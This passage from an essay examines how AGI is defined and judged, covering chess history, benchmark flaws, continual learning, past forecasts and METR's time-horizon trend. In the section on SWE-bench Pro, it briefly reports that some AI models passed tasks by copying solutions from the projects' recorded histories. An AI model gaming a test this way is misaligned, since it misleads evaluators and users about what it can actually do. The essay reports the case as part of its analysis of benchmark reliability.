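| OpenAI's economic definition | OpenAI reports 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not established, and probably no | The share of real jobs it can do without supervision |
| Psychometric definition | No official score; GPT-5 had 57% | Unknown | The full list of abilities, especially long-term memory |
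| Chen and colleagues' standard | Strong results in mathematics, programming and professional work | Yes, as they had already concluded about earlier models | Little that they consider necessary |

The verdicts differ even though every row concerns the same model. A reader who wants a single answer has to choose a row based on what the answer is for. Someone deciding whether to retrain as an accountant should use the economic definition, since Astra's score in a maze would tell her little about that decision. The maze score is highly relevant to a researcher who wants to know whether machines can learn quickly from their own exploration.

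The untested column matters as much as the verdicts. For instance, Astra's scores can't show whether it had practised on invented games in the same style. Such practice would count against it on Chollet's definition.

Astra's abilities are also uneven. The Next Web reports that in the testing company Artificial Analysis's own evaluations at launch, Astra did worse than its predecessor on customer support in banking, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A person who suddenly became eight times as good at unfamiliar games would be unlikely to get worse at reading long documents. Astra's unevenness is a reason not to infer one ability from another, though it doesn't refute a claim of AGI.

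### A framework for judging claims

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for disputes like this one. He argues that before asking whether a system is AGI, institutions should ask whether a definition is fit to settle the question in public. He scores definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Testability: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test.
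- Generality: whether the definition requires breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance.
- Autonomy: whether it states if the system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts.
- Comparison: whether it says which humans, or what other standard, the system has to match.
- Stability: whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

He separately audits, without scoring, who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rule. He doesn't add up the scores, because a total would hide the differences the procedure is meant to expose.

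Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement and scores an example of each.

| Family | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Doing paid work (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels (Google DeepMind) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
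| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

A sixth position is that no single definition of intelligence is possible or desirable, because definitions express values. It can be treated as a boundary case, since it sets no threshold that a system could meet.

In the autonomy column, he finds that only Google DeepMind's levels state exactly what role autonomy plays. The first family doesn't mention it, and in the others a reader has to infer it. This matters for Astra, which has shown what it can do when someone gives it a task, but much less about which tasks it would choose. His score for OpenAI's charter looks too low, though, because the charter specifies "highly autonomous systems" and so makes autonomy a requirement, even if "highly" is vague.

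He applies the procedure to the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the first family could support this, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. The psychometric definition also compares machines with a well-educated adult, but it requires them to match that adult across the whole range of abilities. The argument therefore relies on the same comparison but an easier test.

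This is a useful diagnosis, but parts of the demonstration are already out of date. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%. After the 2026 results, anyone who says the skill-acquisition definition rules out AGI needs a different reason. He also chose the families and scores himself, and acknowledges that independent evaluators still need to try the method. None of his five families covers intelligence as control or as reward across many environments, so the framework leaves out two of the oldest research traditions.

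The framework can't get past its first step with the September claims, because Brockman and Huang gave no definition to score. The audit would record that Brockman's company sells the model and Huang's sells the chips such models run on. It would also record that Marcus has a bet on the outcome and that ARC Prize writes the test and can revise it. Aguilera Briones rightly says that an interest doesn't make a claim false. But an interest does give other people a reason to want a threshold set in advance, like the one Marcus and Brundage set.

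### Facts or words

The philosopher David Chalmers recommends testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing what disagreement remains. Without the word "AGI", Agüera y Arcas and Bach have less to argue about. Both can accept that LLMs handle an open-ended range of requests and that they need enormous amounts of text to learn how. They disagree mainly about which of these facts should determine whether LLMs count as AGI. No experiment could settle that, or whether pretraining counts as experience, or whether memory in a harness belongs to the model.

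Other disagreements remain after the ban. One person might think that Astra learns new skills as readily as people do, while another thinks that it has practised many similar games. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If testers gave it to the September 2026 version of Astra, which OpenAI couldn't have trained on those tasks, the first person should predict a respectable score and the second a very low one. A newer model would be a worse test, because its developer might have prepared for the new format. A low score could also mean that Astra learns well but invents badly, so the testers should include some new games that need no invention.

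Another test would be for a company to give the model an unfamiliar job for six months, with the same instructions and feedback as a new employee. If the model improves as steadily as a person would, the worry about its fixed weights loses most of its practical importance. If it is still making mistakes in June that someone corrected in January, Wang's distinction between adapting to a task and adapting over a lifetime describes a real limit. Whatever definition people choose, Marcus and Brundage also disagree about what will happen by the end of 2027, when their bet ends.

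Even the verbal part of the dispute can have practical consequences. If a contract or law takes effect when AGI arrives, the date depends on how AGI is defined. People may therefore agree about everything Astra can do and still have good reasons to argue about the definition.

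## Does AGI research replace intelligence with tasks it can solve?

In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson (2014) argued that AI researchers had chosen definitions of intelligence to suit the problems they already knew how to solve, and warned AGI researchers against doing the same.

### The 2014 warning

In the 1950s, AI and cognitive science had nearly the same subject, since AI researchers wanted to build a machine like a mind and cognitive scientists wanted to study the mind as a kind of machine. When these goals proved hard, both groups turned to more manageable ones. AI researchers wrote programs for particular problems that only people had been able to solve. A standard textbook praised them for becoming more scientific, because they now built on existing theories, tested their claims and worked on real applications. Wang and colleagues accept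 that the results were valuable, but think the field lost sight of minds in general.

They also object to the method. AI researchers usually state a problem as a function from inputs to outputs, find an algorithm that computes it, and run the algorithm on a machine. If $x$ is the problem, the program computes

$$y = f(x),$$

so the same problem always gets the same treatment and takes the same time, apart from any random choices. A plumber who meets the same leak twice may fix it differently the second time, because she remembers her first attempt or is in more of a hurry. Her solution is closer to

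$$y = f(x, h),$$

where $h$ stands for her past experience and present circumstances. Wang and colleagues allow that each small step in her thinking may follow a fixed algorithm. They want a system that chooses its steps as it goes, so that the whole process hardly ever repeats.

A sceptic can reply that $f(x, h)$ is still an algorithm, with $h$ as one more input. Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that $h$ never repeats exactly, so each such "algorithm" would run only once, and the usual theory of how long an algorithm takes on a given problem would be of little use. Their argument is about how to study intelligence. It doesn't imply that an intelligent machine needs anything beyond ordinary computer programs, and they don't claim that it does.

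Wang and colleagues think cognitive scientists made the opposite mistake by staying too close to human detail. For example, people can keep only a few items in mind at once. An engineer needs to know whether this limit helps people think, perhaps by forcing them to summarise, or is just an accident of how brains evolved. A model that reproduces the limit doesn't answer that. Wang and colleagues want explanations of what every intelligent system should do and why, which would describe people and guide the design of machines.

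### Chess as a substitute for intelligence

Computer chess is a well-documented example of researchers settling for a task they could solve. In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He chose chess because it has exact rules and a clear goal, and because people generally thought it required thinking. Simon believed that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Researchers came to call chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments.

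Shannon distinguished programs that examine every move to a certain depth from programs that examine only promising moves, as people do. He preferred the selective kind and expected the exhaustive kind to play slowly and badly. But his article described only the exhaustive kind in detail, as Ensmenger points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011).

That method, minimax, assumes that each player will make the best available move. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and a scoring rule gives higher numbers to positions that are better for White. After A, Black can reach positions worth +1 or +4, and after B, positions worth −5 or +9. Black will pick the lower number each time, so A is worth +1, B is worth −5, and White plays A. Once the program finds the −5, it can skip the +9, because B can't be worth more than −5 and A is worth +1.

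Minimax was easy to program, and it played better as computers got faster, even when researchers learned nothing more about thought. Chess also had a rating system, so researchers could show steady progress when much of AI had little to report. After a minimax program won the computer championships of the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned selective programs.

Deep Blue took this approach furthest. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe a machine with 480 special chess chips that examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches against Garry Kasparov. In three minutes, it could check every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting both sides, and it followed the most forcing lines further. But speed wasn't enough to beat Kasparov, who won their 1996 match 4–2. Deep Blue's designers then spent most of their time improving how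 it scored positions. The new version weighed more than 8,000 features, some added to address specific problems in its earlier games, and it won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought science had suffered for the sake of the victory. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent decades breeding fruit flies to race. Early programs had ignored unpromising moves, and one had rejected moves that resembled past failures. Programmers dropped both techniques because raw computing power won more games.

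Tournament programs also lacked the human ability to divide a position into parts. McCarthy imagined chess on a board four times as wide. If each quarter offers about 40 moves, the whole board offers about 160, and looking 4 moves ahead means examining $160^4$, or about 655 million, sequences. Someone who treats the quarters separately examines only $4 \times 40^4$, or about 10 million, before considering how they interact. McCarthy expected people to play this game almost as well as ordinary chess, but he expected the programs of his time to struggle.

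Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced few fundamental ideas and, unlike fruit fly research, had no later revival. That conclusion was fair in 2011 but now looks premature. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. It examined roughly 60,000 chess positions per second, far fewer than Deep Blue, though it did much more calculation on each. Kasparov cites it as evidence that chess is still useful for studying thought. The earlier mistake therefore lay in rewarding victory by any method, rather than in choosing chess, when the aim was to understand intelligence.

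### The AI effect

After Deep Blue won at chess, many people decided that the game hadn't required much intelligence after all. This is an example of the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. One explanation is that people shift their standards, perhaps because they want to keep something special for humans. Another is that the task was a poor proxy for intelligence all along, and people noticed only when a machine did it without being intelligent in any other way.

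Wang and colleagues think even laypeople correctly sense a difference between human thinking and a program that follows a fixed procedure. They therefore doubt that people will come to see their own minds as "merely algorithmic" once machines can do everything.

Drew McDermott, who had warned of an AI winter in 1984, agreed that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent but thought most people gave the wrong reason. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he says the machine was too narrow, since it couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He rejects the complaint that it only searched "blindly", because any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that aren't intelligent themselves. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. She isn't aware of doing this, so the right move just occurs to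 her and we call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, we would call it mechanical because we could watch it check each position.

McDermott's argument helps to separate the two explanations. Someone who objects after each success that the machine is "only computing" is probably shifting the standard, because that objection applies to every possible computer. Objecting that a machine can only play chess is different, because another machine might be able to do more.

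Newell, Simon and their colleague Clifford Shaw wrote in 1958 that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons. In 1996, the year before Kasparov lost, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter remarked that a chess player could "bypass deep thinking". So these people can't fairly be accused of inventing a new condition after the defeat. For chess, the evidence mostly supports the view that the task was a poor proxy for intelligence.

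### Steering by benchmarks

By the test for repeated mistakes, tournament chess was an error for anyone who wanted to understand intelligence, but not for those who just wanted a strong chess program. AGI developers now compare models by benchmark scores, much as chess programmers compared ratings. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes a "Narrow AI trap", in which a team under pressure for quick results uses its own ingenuity to raise a score instead of building a system that can solve the problem for itself. Voss has an interest in this diagnosis because his company promotes a rival approach, but the diagnosis fits Deep Blue's 8,000 features well.

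A coding benchmark's score can mislead even about the task it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code to pass a set of tests. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026 because models had increasingly been trained on the problems (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

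Some of the tests were also faulty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. On these problems, the benchmark can reward memory more than skill, because a programmer who writes a different correct fix may fail, while a model that has memorized the project's original fix will pass.

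OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. It later noted that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited this benchmark too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the flawed tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. If 30% of the public tasks are flawed, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the flawed ones to reach 80.3%. Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a good programmer can sometimes guess what a vague task requires. But the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

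This differs from what happened in chess. Deep Blue was excellent at chess, whereas a high score on a flawed coding benchmark may overstate a model's skill at coding. OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within months, while chess programmers pursued tournament victories for decades. But even a flawless coding benchmark would measure only coding, so improving the tests isn't enough to answer the charge that researchers have replaced intelligence with a task.

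### Abilities nobody targeted

Pretraining gives developers a better answer. Deep Blue's skill at chess gave it no other ability, but training a model to predict varied text can produce abilities that nobody set out to build. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2, an early LLM from 2019, could translate some French into English, though much worse than systems built for translation. Its developers had removed non-English pages from its training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text.

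Wang and colleagues' charge that researchers give up generality to work on separate problems fits pretraining badly. Predicting text is a single task, like winning at chess, but doing it well across millions of subjects requires many different skills, while chess requires only skill at the game. Computer chess was a dead end for so long because progress stayed within the game, which hasn't happened with pretraining.

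The charge fits the later stages of training better. Developers apply reinforcement learning heavily to mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers, which is close to Shannon's reason for choosing chess. Abilities that are harder to check may then get less attention. GPT-6 Astra's launch results included a large jump on unfamiliar games and a decline on long documents. This suggests that progress on one task doesn't always spread to others, though one model's results can't establish how common this is.

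### Models that stop learning

Making a system broader also doesn't resolve the complaint that it follows fixed procedures. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) imagine telling a factory system to immediately stop making one product and start making another, using mostly the same tools. They call the ability to respond immediately "work on command", and treat it as the practical meaning of general intelligence. In their view, a trained neural network can't do this, because its weights stay the same however many unfamiliar inputs it receives. Someone has to retrain it, which costs money and may stop production.

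Steunebrink and colleagues' conclusion doesn't follow from fixed weights alone, because an LLM can still adapt within a conversation, which serves as $h$. But they are right that a model with fixed weights has no equally good way to improve over a month of practice, as a factory worker would with the new product.

Research on continual learning tries to let a model keep changing its weights without losing what it knows. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages older skills. A model with two weights is enough to show why. Suppose an old task requires $w_1 = 2$, and the model starts with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$. A new task requires $w_1 + w_2 = 5$. Ordinary training changes both weights equally and ends at

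$$w_1 = 3.5, \quad w_2 = 1.5,$$

which solves the new task but ruins the old one. Changing only $w_2$, to 3, solves both.

In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta applied a similar idea to a language model by updating only the small part of its memory most relevant to new facts. The model's score on a set of older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the weights. In the same year, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built SEAL, a model that writes its own study notes about a passage and then trains on them. This raised the share of questions it answered correctly about passages it could no longer see from 33.5% to 47%. But as it studied more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Both experiments used small models, so they don't show whether these methods would work for a large model that learns from its users for years.

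The 2014 paper complained that few researchers thought a system should keep learning throughout its life. That is no longer true, but most models still stop learning once they are released. This is now better described as an unsolved problem than as a mistake AGI researchers have overlooked.

### Is AGI the wrong goal?

Wang and colleagues want AI researchers to return to general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want them to stop using it as the field's guiding aim. They identify six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

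- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can properly test.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices.
- Goal lottery: luck and incentives determine what researchers pursue, whatever its merits.
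- Generality debt: researchers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it should do.
- Normalized exclusion: affected communities and experts in other fields have little say in the goals.

The worry about bad science is partly statistical. Suppose a team tries a model on 20 tasks and has a 5% chance of getting an impressive result on each by luck alone. The chance of at least one such result is

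$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A team that explores in this way should test its finding again on new data. "General intelligence" is so vague a concept that almost any success seems to confirm it if the team presents a lucky result as a planned test.

The goal lottery also helps to explain the history of computer chess, where minimax spread partly because it suited the available computers and produced victories that researchers could publicise. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the same incentives in the pursuit of benchmark records, and doubt that even ARC avoids them. Generality debt is the trap most specific to AGI. "General" may mean that a system performs many tasks, could be trained for any task, or copes with unfamiliar data. A team that doesn't choose among these meanings can't tell whether it has succeeded, and engineers can't test a system under normal operating conditions if its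 makers claim that it works everywhere.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals, many different approaches and a wider range of people setting the goals. They acknowledge that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, and cite Google DeepMind's levels as a promising attempt. But they think that a single goal conflicts with pursuing many specific ones, and that the word "AGI" encourages hype however carefully researchers define it.

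Defenders of a general goal can argue that beating the world chess champion was so specific a goal that researchers could achieve it while learning little about thinking. Wang and colleagues also share Pennachin and Goertzel's doubts about building mental abilities one at a time. GPT-2's translations suggest that aiming at something broad can produce useful abilities that a list of specific goals would have missed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest benefiting people as the overall goal, if the field needs one, but what benefits people is at least as open to dispute as what intelligence is. They can reply that researchers have established ways to find out whether a particular tool helps its users.

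These arguments support having some researchers pursue general intelligence, but not giving them most of the field's money and computers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for many approaches, which leaves room for AGI research. Their case for specific goals is strongest when someone puts a system to use. A hospital that buys a general model to read X-rays still needs to know how often it misses a fracture, which no measure of its general intelligence will show.

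## Does AGI research mistake early success for nearness to the goal?

Researchers can aim at general intelligence and still misjudge how far away it is. Critics say AI researchers have made this mistake since the 1950s by taking each new method's first successes as a sign that the method would lead to the goal. This criticism is more about forecasts than methods, so the best evidence is what people predicted, when, and what happened next.

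### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this error the first-step fallacy, and Dreyfus adopted the name. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) points out that calling something a first step already assumes a successful last step, when even real progress doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

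One person may think that progress will continue smoothly from today's programs to AGI, while another expects it to stop at an obstacle further on. Both expect today's programs to work, so the programs' success can't settle who is right. Success could settle it only at a point where the second person expects failure, so she has to say where the obstacle is.

In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and in later books, Dreyfus argued that people understand explicit facts against a background of habits, bodily skills and a sense of what matters in a situation. He thought nobody could write this background down as symbols. Early programs succeeded at puzzles because their designers had already decided what was relevant, and he expected the same methods to fail on problems where nobody had done so. Expert systems later failed in much this way. Mitchell explains that the specialists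 who supplied the rules also relied on common sense that they never put into the program. But Dreyfus's argument applies most directly to hand-written symbols, and it is less clear what it implies about a network that learns unwritten regularities from examples.

### The optimists' record

The early forecasts were specific enough to check.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
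| 1954 | Léon Dostert | Machine translation in important fields within three to five years | An official report found it inferior to human translation in 1966 |
| 1958 | Newell and Simon | A computer as world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1958 | Newell and Simon | A computer that proves an important new theorem within ten years | Not by 1968 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines that can do any human work within twenty years | Not by 1980 |
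| 1961 | Shannon | Something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 to 15 years | Not by 1976 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Not by the 1990s |

Mitchell traces Simon's forecast about human work to lectures Simon published in 1960, though most accounts date it to 1965, when it appeared in another of his books. The forecast was wrong by a wide margin whichever date is correct.

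Machine translation shows how a good demonstration can mislead. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM presented a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The organisers had chosen sentences that suited the rules. Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown side, then predicted that machine translation in important fields could well be achieved within five years, perhaps three, and American agencies paid for a decade of research. In 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to them that human translators were faster, more accurate and cheaper, and that it saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. Most of the funding then ended.

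The demonstration had left out most of the difficulty, because a larger vocabulary contains many more ambiguous words. Bar-Hillel's example was "The box was in the pen", said about a child's toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and that fact isn't part of grammar.

Mitchell's examples of overconfident forecasts include Shane Legg's 2008 prediction that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. That prediction was about right by Chen and colleagues' standard, but probably too early by OpenAI's economic definition.

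### The sceptics' record

Bar-Hillel concluded in 1960 that a machine could translate his sentence "The box was in the pen" only if it had a universal encyclopaedia, which he dismissed as a fantasy. He was right about the methods of his time, but LLMs now translate the sentence easily because they learned enough facts about boxes and pens from text.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and he enjoyed the story of a ten-year-old who had beaten the leading one. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, Richard Greenblatt's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He protested that he had only described existing programs and had never said that computers couldn't play chess. That was accurate, but he had used chess to illustrate limits that he thought AI would soon reach. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, says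 Dreyfus also claimed that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was an opponent and may have put the claim unkindly, but robots have since beaten amateurs at the game.

In 2021, Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but ChatGPT, released the following year, could do so. Her wider argument doesn't depend on that example, but the sceptics who were wrong made a similar mistake. They took a real weakness in the programs of their day as a limit on what computers could do, which is no safer than taking an early success as a sign that the goal is near.

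### Names that assume success

McDermott suggested in 1976 that AI researchers misled themselves through the names they gave parts of their programs. A researcher who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics" and advised the researcher to name the loop "G0034" instead, then see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. His point was that the name is no evidence either way, so a loop called "G0034" might still turn out to understand.

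Mitchell includes this in a list of four fallacies that she thinks lead to overconfident forecasts:

- Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. This is the assumption behind the first-step fallacy.
- Whatever is easy for people is easy for machines, and whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Chess turned out to be easier for computers than walking down a crowded pavement.
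- Wishful mnemonics describe what machines do. Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to benchmarks. When a model beats people on a "reading comprehension" test, journalists report that it reads better than people, though it may have exploited accidental patterns in the questions.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body.

The fallacy about easy and hard things is the most useful for judging current forecasts. Today's most influential forecasts use a scale based on how long tasks take people, which should be interpreted carefully if human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty.

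### METR's time horizon

The scale comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors watch METR's chart so closely that some people credit it with holding up the global stock market.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, $P$, to the human time, $t$. The curve has the form

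$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

The number $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, since $P$ is one half when $t = h$, and $k$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, $h$ is about 12 hours, and the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about 70 minutes, so $k$ is about 0.6. On that curve, it would succeed about a third of the time at tasks that take a person 40 hours.

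McDermott might have objected to the name. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. Nor does the model have an even chance at every 12-hour task. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

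Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about threefold each year. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about seventeenfold each year. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, or eightfold growth each year.

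Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

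The intervals widen at the top because METR can locate a model's limit only with tasks the model often fails, and it had few such tasks left. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Opus 4.6 seemed to double the record within about two months, but its 80% horizon was only 4 minutes longer than GPT-5.2's, so much of the jump may be noise.

### How far to trust the trend

A mistake in the horizons doesn't necessarily affect the doubling time. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor $c$, each horizon becomes $ch$, and on a logarithmic scale

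$$\log(ch) = \log c + \log h,$$

so the line shifts but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with different treatments of the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times never changed by more than 10%. The check couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

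The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This supports Mitchell's warning about human difficulty, but it doesn't favour the sceptics, because models had passed the easier range by about the end of 2024 and their horizons kept growing quickly in the harder one.

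Other critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praises the care that went into the problems but rejects human time as a general measure of difficulty. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a program can score every task, that no task involves working with others, and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides a partial check from the company's records of its own research. It estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. This suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat less than three hours on real work, far below the 17 hours that METR measured for an earlier model. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are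 new to a project, and an insider would finish the same task sooner.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this kind of data to argue that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and other parts of OpenAI's data look better. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at that success rate, which was below 80%, roughly doubled in seven months.

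### What would show that AGI is near

A steady trend is better evidence than a single success because it can be used to make predictions that could turn out wrong. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every seven months, and models have since improved faster than that. But computers' chess ratings also rose for decades without bringing them closer to general intelligence. To infer that AGI is near, a forecaster has to say where AGI lies on the scale and show that everything AGI requires improves along with the score.

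Suppose AGI requires a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from 16 hours, that is 7 doublings, which would take 28 months at four months each or 49 months at seven. If the starting point is only 3 hours, as OpenAI's records suggest, the faster schedule slips by about 10 months. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work therefore makes little difference to the date, but a widening gap could delay it a lot, and an ability that doesn't improve would invalidate the calculation.

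Judgement might be such an ability. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they still had trouble planning experiments and judging research.

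Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly, so a score of zero on a test may not last. But a program can check whether a player has won an ARC-AGI-3 game, which makes practice easy. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a research direction was worth choosing. The decisive evidence would be steady improvement on tasks whose results are hard to judge, especially if developers had not trained on them. Further records in mathematics and programming would add much less.

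### Forecasts that AI outran

The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were too optimistic, but many recent ones have been too cautious. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, found that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March this already seemed much too low, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

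The pace of progress has also surprised people who study it closely. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. It found that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the published version omits most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it.

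*AI #196*, a late-November newsletter by thezvi, also shows the contrast between checkable and uncheckable work. It reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic then cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it would far exceed the kind of theorem Newell and Simon had in mind. The same issue describes AI models as still remarkably bad at writing.

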